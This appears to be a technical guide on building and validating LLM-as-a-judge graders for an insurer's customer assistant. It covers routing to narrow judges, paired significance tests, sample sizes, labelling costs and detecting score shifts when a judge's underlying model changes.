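The insurer can label and grade each turn separately, but it should keep at least one check on the whole conversation. Otherwise, an advice judge could pass a reply that calls the doctor's referral the customer's best argument, while a letter judge passes a letter that never mentions the referral, and the inconsistency would go undetected.

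### What misrouting costs

The router can be a cheap model with a short prompt that defines the intents and tells it to choose one. A team could also adapt designs made for routing requests to the models that answer them. *RouteJudge* (2026) lists designs that look for the most similar past requests, train a classifier, or estimate how difficult a request is.

Whatever the design, routing errors reduce the benefit of a split. Suppose the insurer adds one narrow judge, for advice, and keeps the general judge for everything else. The change in overall accuracy is

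net gain = s·r·g − (1 − s)·f·l

Here, s is the share of requests that ask for advice, r is the share of those that reach the advice judge, and g is how many points more accurate the advice judge is on them than the general judge. Among all other requests, f is the share that the router wrongly sends to the advice judge, and l is how many points of accuracy are lost on those.

Suppose a third of requests ask for advice, the router sends 90% of them to the advice judge, and that judge is 8 points better on them than the general judge. The router also sends the advice judge 5% of the other requests, on which it is 9.5 points worse. The overall gain is (1/3 × 0.9 × 8) − (2/3 × 0.05 × 9.5), or 2.1 points. Perfect routing would give 2.7.

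With the same router, a split can be harmful when the intent is rare. If only 5% of requests ask for advice, the first term falls to 0.36 and the second rises to 0.45, for a net loss of about 0.1 points. More than half of the requests sent to the advice judge would then be for something else. With these figures, the split breaks even when about 6% of requests ask for advice.

Accurate routing matters even more if the insurer replaces the general judge altogether, because every misrouted item goes to the wrong narrow judge. If each narrow judge is g points better on its own intent and l points worse on the others, and the router sends a fraction r of items to the right judge, the net gain is r·g − (1 − r)·l. If g is only 2 points and l is still 9.5, a router as accurate as Auto-J's classifier, at 72.55%, would make grading about 1.2 points worse. The router would have to be right about 83%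 of the time to break even.

The team has to estimate all of these quantities on held-out items. It can estimate r and f by comparing the router's choices with human intent labels, and l by running the narrow judge on items that don't belong to it. It should also test the whole system with the router switched on, since the router may make its mistakes on items that are already hard to grade.

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, tested routing on real data. Reward models are models trained to score answers, usually so that another model can learn from the scores. Wu and Lu trained a router to choose one of four for each pair of answers. They kept only pairs that at least one of the four judged correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%. The percentages of correct choices were:

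| | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| Majority vote of all four | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Learned router | 90.3 | 87.9 |

On data from the same source as some of the router's training examples, routing gained almost nine points over the best single model. On new data, RewardBench 2, it gained 0.3 points, or eight pairs out of 2,939. A larger model inside the router raised accuracy on the new data only to 88.1%. An insurer that trains its router on last year's requests could lose much of the benefit when customers start asking for new things.

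A simpler scheme, routing by category, would have done better on the new data. RewardBench 2 sorts its items into categories such as factuality, maths and safety. Sending each of the five categories in the test to the reward model that did best on it would have got 2,632 pairs right, or 89.6%. This estimate is generous because it uses the test items themselves to choose the models and assumes perfect category labels, yet it is only 1.9 points above the best single model. The four reward models also differ in their training, so routing between narrow judges that differ only in their prompts may help even less.

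### Sending uncertain items to a general judge

Li and colleagues told their classifier to answer "default" when it was uncertain. An insurer's router can do the same and send those items to its general judge, along with requests that fit none of the categories.

The right threshold follows from the same gain and loss. If the router gives a probability p that a request asks for advice, sending it to the advice judge helps on average only when p·g is greater than (1 − p)·l, which means

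p > l / (g + l)

With a loss of 9.5 points, the threshold is 54% if the gain is 8 points and 83% if the gain is 2. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, so the team should check that about 70% of the requests given a probability of 70% are for advice. Confidence levels in a model's written output, such as "90% sure", may fail this check.

A cautious router loses some of the gain but avoids most of the loss. Suppose a fallback lowers the share of advice requests reaching the advice judge from 90% to 85%, and the share of other requests sent there from 5% to 1%. When a third of requests ask for advice, the net gain rises slightly, from 2.1 to 2.2 points. When only 5% do, a net loss of 0.1 points becomes a gain of about 0.25.

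The insurer has to keep validating the general judge on the requests it still receives, which are likely to be vaguer and harder to grade than average. It should also track the share of requests that go to that judge. If the share rises from 10% to 25% in a month, customers may have started asking for something the categories don't cover, and reading 50 of those requests will usually show what it is.

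## Testing whether a split is worth making

The insurer could split its judge by quality dimension, topic or intent, but results elsewhere are too mixed to show which split, if any, would help. It has to test a proposed split on its own replies, in eight steps:

1. Experts label a random sample of replies, and someone tags each reply with its topic and intent.
2. The general judge grades the sample, and the team calculates its accuracy for each topic, intent and quality dimension.
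3. The team tests whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.
4. It looks for the cause of the weakest results.
5. It tries the cheapest repair.
6. If the repair fails, it builds a narrow judge.
7. Both judges grade the same held-out items.
8. If the narrow judge wins, both grade a second set of items that the team has never used.

The team can stop at step 3 if the general judge is about equally good everywhere, and at step 5 if a repair works. The flowchart in hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, also puts specialised judges after expert labelling, a check of the judge's agreement with the expert, and error analysis.

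### Finding the weak topic

In a made-up example, the insurer's experts label 300 replies on each of three topics. The team uses 100 from each topic for development and holds back the other 200. The general judge's verdicts on the held-out replies compare with the experts' as follows:

| Topic | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Claims | 178 | 22 | 89% |
| Medical cover | 146 | 54 | 73% |
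| All replies | 504 | 96 | 84% |

A chi-square test shows whether a judge that was equally accurate on every topic could plausibly have produced these counts. Such a judge would be expected to get 168 right and 32 wrong on each topic. The test compares each of the six observed counts with its expected count:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

The total is 27, of which medical cover contributes 18. With three topics, the test has two degrees of freedom, so the total would exceed 6 by chance only 5% of the time. It would reach 27 by chance in about one in 760,000 samples, so the judge almost certainly isn't equally good on all three topics.

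This test assumes that each topic has its own items. It doesn't work for quality dimensions, because the same reply gets grades for accuracy, completeness and tone. The paired test below handles that case.

Whoever tags the replies should do so before seeing any of the judge's verdicts. Otherwise it's easy to define a category to fit the judge's errors, such as "medical cover, but only the complicated questions", and the judge will then look bad at that category because of how it was chosen.

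The sample from each topic also has to be random. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) sampled user-rated chatbot responses so that those users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. The estimates were biased, and collecting more labels didn't reduce the bias. If the insurer adds replies from complaints to its medical sample but not to its billing sample, medical could easily look like a weak topic when it isn't.

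### Finding the cause and trying a repair

The team first checks that the experts agree with one another on medical cover more than the judge agrees with them. It then reads the judge's errors in the development set, leaving the 200 held-out replies unread so that it can use them to compare the two judges.

Some correct verdicts are worth reading too, because a judge can reach them for the wrong reason. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check the short messages Netflix shows to explain its recommendations. When a judge and a person both fail a message, a second model compares their reasons, and a mismatch counts as an error. On 300 pairs of reasons, this second model agreed with trained raters 98.6% of the time. The insurer's judge might correctly fail the MRI reply, but only because the reply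 is too short. It would then probably pass a longer reply with the same omission.

The easiest repairs are those described earlier, such as adding the approval rule, supplying reference answers or switching to a stronger model. If the insurer only needs average scores, it can correct the judge's offset separately for each topic. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends a separate correction for each domain and metric. In retail, one of its domains, a simple linear correction was enough because both judges' scores had correlations above 0.9 with human scores.

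If the insurer adds its medical rules and worked examples to the shared prompt, tries a stronger model, and finds no improvement on the development items, it has a reason to build a narrow judge.

### Giving the general judge the same advantages

A new judge usually comes with other improvements. The team writes it months after the old one, using a newer model and better examples, and spends a week tuning it. If it beats the old judge by eight points, any of these changes could be the reason.

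The test isolates the effect of the split only if the general judge has the same model, reference answers, medical rules and examples as the narrow one, and the same amount of tuning. The failed repair already did most of this. The general judge now has everything the medical judge has, plus the rules and examples for billing and claims, so the test only needs to measure whether removing those other topics helps.

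A split can look more useful than it is if the narrow judge has examples that the general judge lacks. Suppose an insurer's existing general judge scores 73%, the narrow judge scores 81%, and the general judge scores 79% when given the narrow judge's examples. The examples then account for six points of the improvement and the split for two, so the insurer could gain the six points without adding a second judge.

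Both judges should get the same number of tuning attempts, using only the development items, because the best of many prompts scores well partly by luck. Even then, a prompt can fit the known failures too closely. *llm judges arent the shortcut you think* (2025) describes a judge for furniture searches that didn't know a "bistro table" is meant for outdoor use. An example in the prompt would fix that error, but according to the article, a judge with many such examples may overfit to those failures.

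The scoring rules should also match. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbots' answers, runs every system on the same held-out items and uses the same rules to read and score the output. If the narrow judge returns six unreadable verdicts and the team drops those items, they may be among the hardest. It's safer to count each unreadable verdict as an error for the judge that produced it.

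### Comparing both judges on the same items

Suppose the general judge, with its new rules and examples, again gets 146 of the 200 medical replies right. The narrow judge corrects 26 of its errors and makes 10 new ones:

| | Narrow judge right | Narrow judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General judge right | 136 | 10 |
| General judge wrong | 26 | 28 |

The narrow judge gets 162 right, or 81%, a gain of eight points. The gain comes entirely from the 36 replies on which the judges disagree, where the narrow judge is right on 26 and wrong on 10. If the judges were equally good, each of these replies would be as likely to favour one as the other, and McNemar's test gives a probability of 0.011 for a result at least this uneven.

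Many researchers use an approximation, which *LLMAdBench* gives as:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With b = 26 and c = 10, this is 6.25, which gives a p-value of 0.012. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the approximation when at least 25 items differ and the exact calculation otherwise. The insurer can always use the exact calculation, since software does it instantly.

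The p-value says nothing about the size of the gain, so the team also needs a confidence interval. If d is the share of verdicts that differ, g is the gain and n is the number of items, the 95% interval is

g ± 1.96 √((d − g²) / n)

Here d is 0.18, g is 0.08 and n is 200, so the interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. The narrow judge is probably better, but its advantage could be trivial or large.

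Ignoring the pairing would change the result. If the team compared 73% with 81% as if the judges had graded separate samples of replies, the p-value would be 0.056, and the team might well abandon a useful judge.

The gain is smaller across all traffic. If a third of replies are about medical cover, an eight-point gain on that topic is a 2.7-point gain overall, and the imperfect router described earlier would reduce this to 2.1. If medical cover makes up only a tenth of traffic, the overall gain is 0.8 points even with perfect routing.

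The team should also check which errors changed. When Kong and colleagues tune a judge, they weight its success at catching bad messages three times as heavily as its success at passing good ones, because Netflix can rewrite a wrongly rejected message but can't take back a bad one that members have seen. Suppose the insurer counts a false alarm as one unit of harm and a missed bad reply as three. If all 26 corrected errors were false alarms and all 10 new ones are missed bad replies, the narrow judge removes 26 units of harm and adds 30, so it is worse overall despite being eight points more accurate.

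### How many items the comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gain of a given size if the gain is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of paired items this takes. For two judges that grade pass or fail, it works out as

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

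The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If 18% of verdicts differ, the formula gives 213 items to detect an eight-point gain and about 1,560 to detect a three-point gain. A slightly more careful version gives about 220 and 1,570. The number of items is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gain, so detecting half the gain takes about four times as many items.

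With its 200 medical replies, the insurer can therefore expect to detect a narrow judge that is eight points better, but would usually miss one that is three points better. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways of reducing bias in judges, says to read a non-significant result as "no evidence of effect at n=400" rather than proof of no effect, and this caution matters even more with only 200 replies.

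The number of labelled items needed also depends on the share of verdicts that differ between the two judges. If the narrow judge changes only 10% of verdicts, about 120 items are enough to detect a gain of eight points. The team can estimate this share before paying for any labels by running both judges on a few hundred unlabelled replies and counting the differences.

Most online calculators assume separate samples, so they may give the wrong sample size. In 40 comparisons between models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the formula for separate samples typically gave a sample size 2.15 times as large as the paired formula did. Adjusting a calculator's output by hand can cause the opposite error and make the sample too small. In one example, the correct number of items was 1,028, but three of the five formulas and tools Kotawala tried led to 515 after a common adjustment for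 pairing.

Related items also provide less information than separate ones. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four gaps were too small for the benchmark to resolve, and this rose to six after allowing for similarities between questions in the same subject. The insurer's replies may also be related, for example if several come from one conversation. If replies come in groups of m, and the comparison between the two judges has a correlation of r within each group, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many items. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the team would need about 400 items instead of 220. A simpler option is to take one reply from each conversation.

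### False alarms among many slices

Three topics and four intents make 12 slices. Even if the general judge is equally good on all of them, testing each one at the 5% level has a good chance of flagging at least one by accident. If the tests are independent, that chance is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives the chance of at least one false positive as 34% for 8 independent tests at the 5% level and 64% for 20. A single chi-square test over all 12 slices avoids this problem at first, but it shows only that the slices differ, and the team still has to work out which ones are weak.

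Three common corrections set stricter thresholds. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the 12 slices needs a p-value below 0.0042. The Holm procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Both keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no more than its rank times 0.05/12, and flags that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value.

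Suppose the four smallest of twelve p-values are 0.001, 0.0044, 0.011 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. Bonferroni flags one slice, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg three. In a trial of services for premature babies at eight sites, Gelman and colleagues found significant benefits at seven sites without a correction, at six with a method that limits the share of false alarms, and at five with Bonferroni.

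Correcting for multiple comparisons often removes many apparent findings about judges. In the main comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, one of the two decision models differed significantly from the ordinary judges in 8 of 27 tests, but only 4 of those differences remained significant after the Holm procedure. Sunkavalli checked all 66 pairs of 12 essay judges to see whether adjusting for severity would reverse which judge in a pair looked better. The largest reversal was 0.029, but with that many pairs it would have had to reach 0.107 to rule out chance.

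Small slices make the problem worse. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared audio models with people at noticing faults in recordings, in 48 combinations of fault and quality dimension with at most eight clips each. Seven combinations showed a significant difference when the study treated the verdicts as separate samples, but only two did in an exact McNemar test. In both of those, people caught the fault in all eight clips and the model caught it in none. That is the most extreme result possible with eight clips, but its p-value is 0.008 and a Bonferroni correction for 48 tests requires about 0.001, so no combination could have passed.

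Choosing the worst slice also distorts the later comparison. Suppose the general judge's true accuracy is 84% on all 12 slices, and the team tests it on 50 items from each. By chance, the worst slice will typically score about 76%. If the team then builds a narrow judge for that slice, with the same true accuracy but unrelated errors, the new judge will score about 84% on the same items and seem eight points better. The insurer's result for medical cover is too far from the others for this effect to explain much of it, but a team with many small slices could be badly misled.

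Fresh items remove this bias, so a team can use a fairly lenient correction, Benjamini–Hochberg, to pick candidates in step 3 and rely on step 8 to reject the false ones. In step 8, it should correct only for the number of narrow judges it tests there, so a single judge needs no correction.

### Partial pooling

A correction makes the team more cautious about flagging a slice but leaves the estimate for each slice as it was. Partial pooling changes the estimates themselves, by moving each slice's accuracy towards the average. Small slices move furthest because their own figures are the least reliable. In its simplest form, the estimate is

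γ × (the slice's accuracy) + (1 − γ) × (average accuracy), where γ = σ² / (σ² + v)

Here σ² is the variance of the true accuracies across slices, and v is the variance that sampling adds to the slice's own figure.

Suppose the average accuracy is 84% and the slices' true accuracies have a standard deviation of six points. One slice has 20 items and scores 65%, and another has 200 items and scores 73%. Sampling error is about 8.2 points for the small slice and 2.6 for the large one, so γ is 0.35 for the small slice and 0.84 for the large one. Pooling raises the small slice's estimate to about 77% and the large slice's to about 75%. The large slice now looks weaker, so it's the better one for an engineer to spend a week on.

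Gelman and colleagues argue that partial pooling usually makes corrections for multiple tests unnecessary, because it pulls extreme results from small groups toward the overall average. They add that it reduces the power to detect real differences less than many traditional corrections do.

Pooling towards a plain average may not improve the estimates much. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft model, on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded answers for each. When they used only each task's own answers, the typical error was 8.2 points, and pooling alone barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used data on how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and pooled more strongly between tasks from the same benchmark.

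They got a larger gain on the chatbot ratings, which they divided into 63 slices. In the quarter of slices with the least reliable estimates, the average 95% interval shrank from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point scale. This method also used a judge's scores and features of the conversations, such as response length. An insurer pooling estimates of its judge's accuracy across slices might similarly use the average reply length in each slice, or how often the judge's grade changes when it grades the same reply twice.

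The method assumes that nobody has a reason beforehand to expect one slice to differ from the rest. The insurer has such a reason for medical cover, which involves networks, approvals and exclusions. Pulling the estimate for that topic towards the one for billing could hide a real weakness. Three topics are also too few to estimate σ² well, so the insurer should pool its 12 slices but not its three large topics.

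### Rules for splitting and merging

The team should write down its decision rule before it sees the results. The insurer might decide that a narrow judge is worth maintaining only if it gains at least five points on its topic and misses no more bad replies than the general judge. It might also treat two judges as equivalent if they are less than three points apart. The whole 90% interval for the difference must then lie between −3 and +3, since a non-significant difference doesn't show equivalence.

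| Narrow judge's gain | Interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 95%: 2 to 14 | Split if fresh items confirm the gain |
| 1 point | 95%: 0.3 to 1.7 | Keep one judge, because the gain is real but too small |
| 0 points | 90%: −2 to 2 | Keep one judge, because the two are equivalent |
| 3 points | 95%: −2 to 8 | Keep one judge for now, and label more items if the gain would matter |

In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, as in the second row, the judges differed significantly but were also at parity. Unlike them, Sunkavalli fixed an equivalence margin before collecting any data. That is better because a team that wants to keep its narrow judges can always find a margin that the results don't meet if it chooses the margin after seeing them.

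The estimated gain has to meet the five-point minimum, but its interval only has to exclude zero. Requiring the whole interval to lie above five points would mean the insurer needs around 1,500 items if the true gain is eight points.

For step 8, suppose the experts label 220 new medical replies. The narrow judge corrects 25 errors and makes 12 new ones, a gain of 5.9 points with an interval from 0.5 to 11 and a p-value of 0.047. This meets the rule, provided the narrow judge doesn't miss more bad replies, so the insurer makes the split. It should plan on a gain of about six points, not the eight from the first test, because only judges with a good first result get this far, and selecting them that way tends to inflate that result. If the gain on the new items had been only three points, the insurer should have kept the general judge, regardless of the first result. With 220 items, a narrow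 judge that really is eight points better will still fail the final test about one time in five.

A split may stop being worthwhile if a newer model can handle all three topics in one prompt or the insurer simplifies its approval rules. The team should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model behind its judges, again giving the general judge the same rules and examples. It can merge the judges if the whole 90% interval for the narrow judge's advantage is below three points.

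Suppose a new model arrives and both judges grade 400 fresh medical replies. The narrow judge corrects 14 of the general judge's errors but makes 12 that the general judge avoids. Its advantage is half a percentage point, with a 90% interval from −1.6 to 2.6, so the insurer merges the judges. Setting the threshold at five points for splitting and three for merging keeps the team from switching back and forth over small changes.

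Showing that two judges are equivalent can take more labels than showing that one is better. If the judges are truly equal but 18% of their verdicts differ, the insurer needs about 1,700 items for an 80% chance that the whole interval falls between −3 and +3. If only 6% differ, about 570 are enough. When the result is inconclusive and labels are expensive, a general judge is the sensible default before a split. After a split, the narrow judge has already passed two tests, so the team should keep it until the evidence for merging is reasonably clear.

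### Two cases from Netflix

Netflix has published one case where it split a judge by quality dimension and another where it repaired a judge it could have split by topic. Netflix TechBlog (2026) describes the first, in which judges check show synopses for four qualities, including tone, clarity and factual accuracy. A single prompt covering all the criteria performed poorly, and a dedicated judge for each one did better. On about 600 synopses, the finished system agreed with Netflix's creative writers at least 85% of the time.

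The team then further split factual accuracy among four judges, one each for the plot, the cast and crew, awards, and details such as genre and release date. Each judge receives only the material it needs, such as a list of awards, and a synopsis fails if any of the four fails it. The post reports a significant improvement in accuracy.

This is good evidence that narrow judges can work in production, but weaker evidence that the first split caused the improvement. The post gives no accuracy figure for the single prompt. It also describes choosing metadata for each judge's criterion and tuning the prompts separately, but mentions no similar work on the single prompt. That may be why Netflix found a clear benefit, while Rao and Callison-Burch, who kept the wording of the criteria fixed, mostly found that one judge and several performed about equally. The second split was partly meant to narrow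 the material given to each judge, since the team had found that too much context reduced accuracy. A fair comparison would use one judge with all four sets of material and the same tuning.

Some of the improvements reported in the post are small. For example, letting the tone judge reason at length and then summarise its reasoning raised its accuracy from 86.55% to 87.85%. If Netflix measured this on all 600 synopses, the new version got about eight more right overall, which would be statistically significant only if the two versions gave different verdicts on at most about a dozen synopses. The change also made the explanations easier to read, which was a reason to adopt it anyway.

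Kong and colleagues' system for recommendation messages also has a separate judge for each of its three essential criteria. Tuning improved only the judges whose original rubrics could still be made better. One judge was already near its ceiling, and neither of the two tuning methods made a noticeable difference to it.

Weekly reviews of about 300 messages then revealed errors concentrated in particular genres. Some messages, for example, compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When a pattern like this recurs, the team's writing experts revise the labelling guidelines and the team retunes the affected judges, rather than building a separate judge for the genre. Human raters follow the same guidelines, so each revision changes the standard for both people and judges.

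These genre errors may not have lowered the judges' agreement with people, so a test of accuracy by slice could have missed them. The 300 messages included too few comedy messages for any of the tests above, but enough for a reader to notice that the guidelines lacked a rule.

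## What many narrow judges cost to run and maintain

Netflix's team reviews about 300 messages a week to keep three message judges accurate. If reviewers grade each message on all three criteria, they make almost 47,000 judgments a year. The insurer's accuracy test doesn't measure this work, so a narrow judge can pass the test and still take more work to maintain than it is worth.

Running judges uses model calls and tokens and adds delay, all of which increase with the number of replies graded. Maintaining them requires expert labels, repeated validation, prompt changes and staff time. This work increases with the number of judges, including those that rarely grade anything.

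### Calls, tokens and delay

Running a judge is cheap. With one criterion per call, Rao and Callison-Burch paid $0.37 per 1,000 verdicts for Luna, $0.84 for DeepSeek and $4.11 for Gemini. If the insurer's assistant sends 10,000 replies a month and the judges grade each on six dimensions, the 60,000 verdicts cost about $22 a month with Luna or $247 with Gemini. Splitting by topic or intent adds only the cost of the router's calls. Separate calls for each dimension cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as one call for all of them.

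Moving to a more expensive model can raise costs much more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra cost eight times as much as Luna for the same verdicts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost three times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three such models with their cheaper counterparts on nine panels. Only two of the 27 comparisons showed a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, both on learners' essays. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.8 points less accurate overall than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is newer.

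Delay matters if a judge has to approve a reply before the customer sees it. Six separate calls can run at the same time, so the customer waits only for the slowest. But providers limit how quickly users can send requests. Perplexity allowed Rao and Callison-Burch ten requests a second. A typical request took only 0.39 seconds, but the limit accounted for most of the time Perplexity's model took. At six calls per reply, the same limit would let the insurer check fewer than two replies a second.

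Prompt caching makes long, specialised prompts affordable. Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens, or $0.02 if they come from the cache. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.15, or $0.003 from the cache. If the medical-cover prompt opens with 20,000 tokens of rules, those rules cost $40 over 10,000 replies with Luna at full price, and about $4 from the cache.

A judge for a rare topic may get no caching discount, because providers keep text in the cache for only a limited time. It may even cost more, since OpenAI charges $0.25 per million tokens to cache Luna's prompts. If the verdicts aren't urgent, the team can save up the rare topic's replies and grade them together once a day.

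### Counting the expert labels

Suppose the insurer now distinguishes eight topics, five intents and six quality dimensions. One judge per combination would mean 240 judges. Experts can grade the same reply on all six dimensions, so the number of test items depends on the 40 combinations of topic and intent. With 200 items for each combination, the insurer needs 8,000 items and 48,000 expert judgments.

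Hourly rates for graders vary widely. Dev and colleagues paid administrative assistants $60 an hour, less overhead, to grade essays, and each took about five hours for 47 essays, or six minutes per essay. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour. Insurance experts probably cost something in between. If an expert takes six minutes to grade a reply on all six dimensions, the test labels cost:

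| Plan | Items | Judgments | Hours | At $60 an hour | At $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items for each of 40 topic-intent slices | 8,000 | 48,000 | 800 | $48,000 | $400,000 |
| 200 items for each of 8 topics | 1,600 | 9,600 | 160 | $9,600 | $80,000 |
| One narrow judge for one dimension, tested twice | 420 | 420 | up to 42 | up to $2,520 | up to $21,000 |

Having a second expert label every item doubles these figures, and labeling development items costs extra. Gemini could produce the same 48,000 verdicts for about $200. Even at $60 an hour, the labels in the top row cost as much as having Gemini grade 1.9 million replies on six dimensions.

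The second plan saves money by using each label twice. Every reply has both a topic and an intent, so 1,600 replies also include 320 for each intent if the intents are evenly spread. An intent that makes up 5% of the sample would have only 80 replies, so the team would have to label more. This plan can't reliably measure every pair of topic and intent, such as advice about medical cover. Partial pooling gives a rough estimate for each pair, and the team can label more replies where the estimate looks bad.

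The last row shows the cost of the insurer's earlier test of a medical-cover judge, which used 200 held-out replies and 220 fresh ones. The test costs far less because the team builds a judge only where it has found a weakness.

Using fewer items per slice is a worse way to save. If 10% of replies are bad, 200 items contain about 20 bad ones. A judge that catches 12 of those could have a true catch rate from 39% to 78%. Fifty items would contain only about five bad replies, too few to tell a good judge from a poor one.

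### When the model behind a judge changes

A team can validate a judge carefully and then find that its provider has replaced the model. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, where the 12 judges spanned 219 points out of 1,000, moving to a newer model from the same provider also changed the average score:

| Old model | New model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
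| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they weren't all in the same direction. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have lowered a school's student scores by 133 points even if the students' writing hadn't changed. Estimating each version's offset from 100 human-graded essays removed the false decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Sunkavalli used models hosted on Amazon's platform, so these figures may include the effects of changes to the software that runs the models.

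Partway through the study, Sunkavalli also lost access to Sonnet 4, which its provider had restricted as a legacy model. Sonnet 4 had graded all the Brazilian essays but none of the English ones. If the insurer lost access to a model that ran 240 of its prompts, it would have to validate all of them on another model at once.

An anchor set helps the team notice such changes. Re-grading 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. For an 80% chance of detection, the approximate number of anchors is

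m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

where δ is the shift in the average score and s is the standard deviation of the change from essay to essay. If s is 60 points, a shift of 45 points takes about 14 anchors and a shift of 19 points about 78.

Twenty anchors are too few for most pass-or-fail judges, because a verdict holds much less information than an average of three scores on a 1,000-point scale. If a new version changes 14% of the insurer's verdicts and lowers the pass rate by ten points, the number of anchors needed is about 100 by the earlier formula for paired verdicts.

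The same anchors can correct the offset, but the benefit soon levels off. The judges' typical error was 191 points without correction, 167 with ten human-graded essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Even after correction with 100 anchors, the harshest cheap judge put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600.

### Changes that an average doesn't show

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. Each upgrade caused a different problem:

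| Upgrade | Effect on scores | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Rose by about a third of a standard deviation | Correct the offset |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Fell for weak proposals and rose for strong ones | Regrade old items, or keep the old version |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | Don't use the new version |

The new Gemma may well be the better judge, since it separated sound proposals from flawed ones much more clearly than the old version did. But no fixed correction can make its scores comparable with the old version's.

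The new Mistral still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations could easily miss the failure. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. On code reviews, the same upgrade made the judge more lenient, but it could still tell good work from bad. Even if the billing anchors look fine after an upgrade, the insurer can't assume the upgrade is safe for medical cover, so each narrow judge needs its own anchors.

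Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on 48 anchors. It checks whether more than half of the scores are identical, whether the ranking changes more than it does when one version grades twice, and whether more than 10% of items cross the pass mark. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the audit recommended correcting the offset. The correction reduced the share of proposals that one version passed and the other failed from 33% to 19%, which is still high. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so a team should check them against its own judges.

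The insurer has 800 anchors, 20 for each of the 40 slices, and re-grading them all on six dimensions costs less than $2 with Luna. Staff time costs more. If the team tests all 240 judges every month at the 5% level, it should expect 12 false alarms a month even when nothing has changed. If an engineer takes two hours to rule out each one, they take up three working days a month.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

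When the assistant's scores fall, its replies may have become worse or the judge may have become harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge re-grade a human-labelled anchor after every few live items. Changes to the assistant can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge has changed.

With scores from 0 to 1, Li defines the gap on an anchor as

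g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

and calls its average at the start g₀. To detect a more lenient judge, the monitor starts with W = 1 and updates it after each anchor:

W ← W × (1 + λ(g − g₀))

The monitor sets λ using only earlier anchors. While the judge is unchanged, the multiplier averages 1, so the chance that W ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If a more lenient judge made every multiplier 1.05, W would pass 100 after 95 anchors. Li watches for changes in both directions on five quality dimensions, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new anchor, gave false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing changed.

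Li tested the method on assistant replies and summaries by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.072. With 50 anchors and a re-grade after every 20 items, the monitor detected the change in only 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and a re-grade after every five items, it detected the change in every run on the replies and in 83% of runs on the summaries, typically after about 500 items.

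Sunkavalli needed fewer anchors because he compared both versions on the same essays, which cancels much of the variation between essays. A team can do this when it knows the version is about to change, while Li's monitor is for unannounced changes.

Too few anchors can cause a worse error than a missed change. When Li made the judge much harsher, the monitor using the smaller anchor set wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the replies and 58 of 60 on the summaries. A team that trusted those alarms might have withdrawn a good release.

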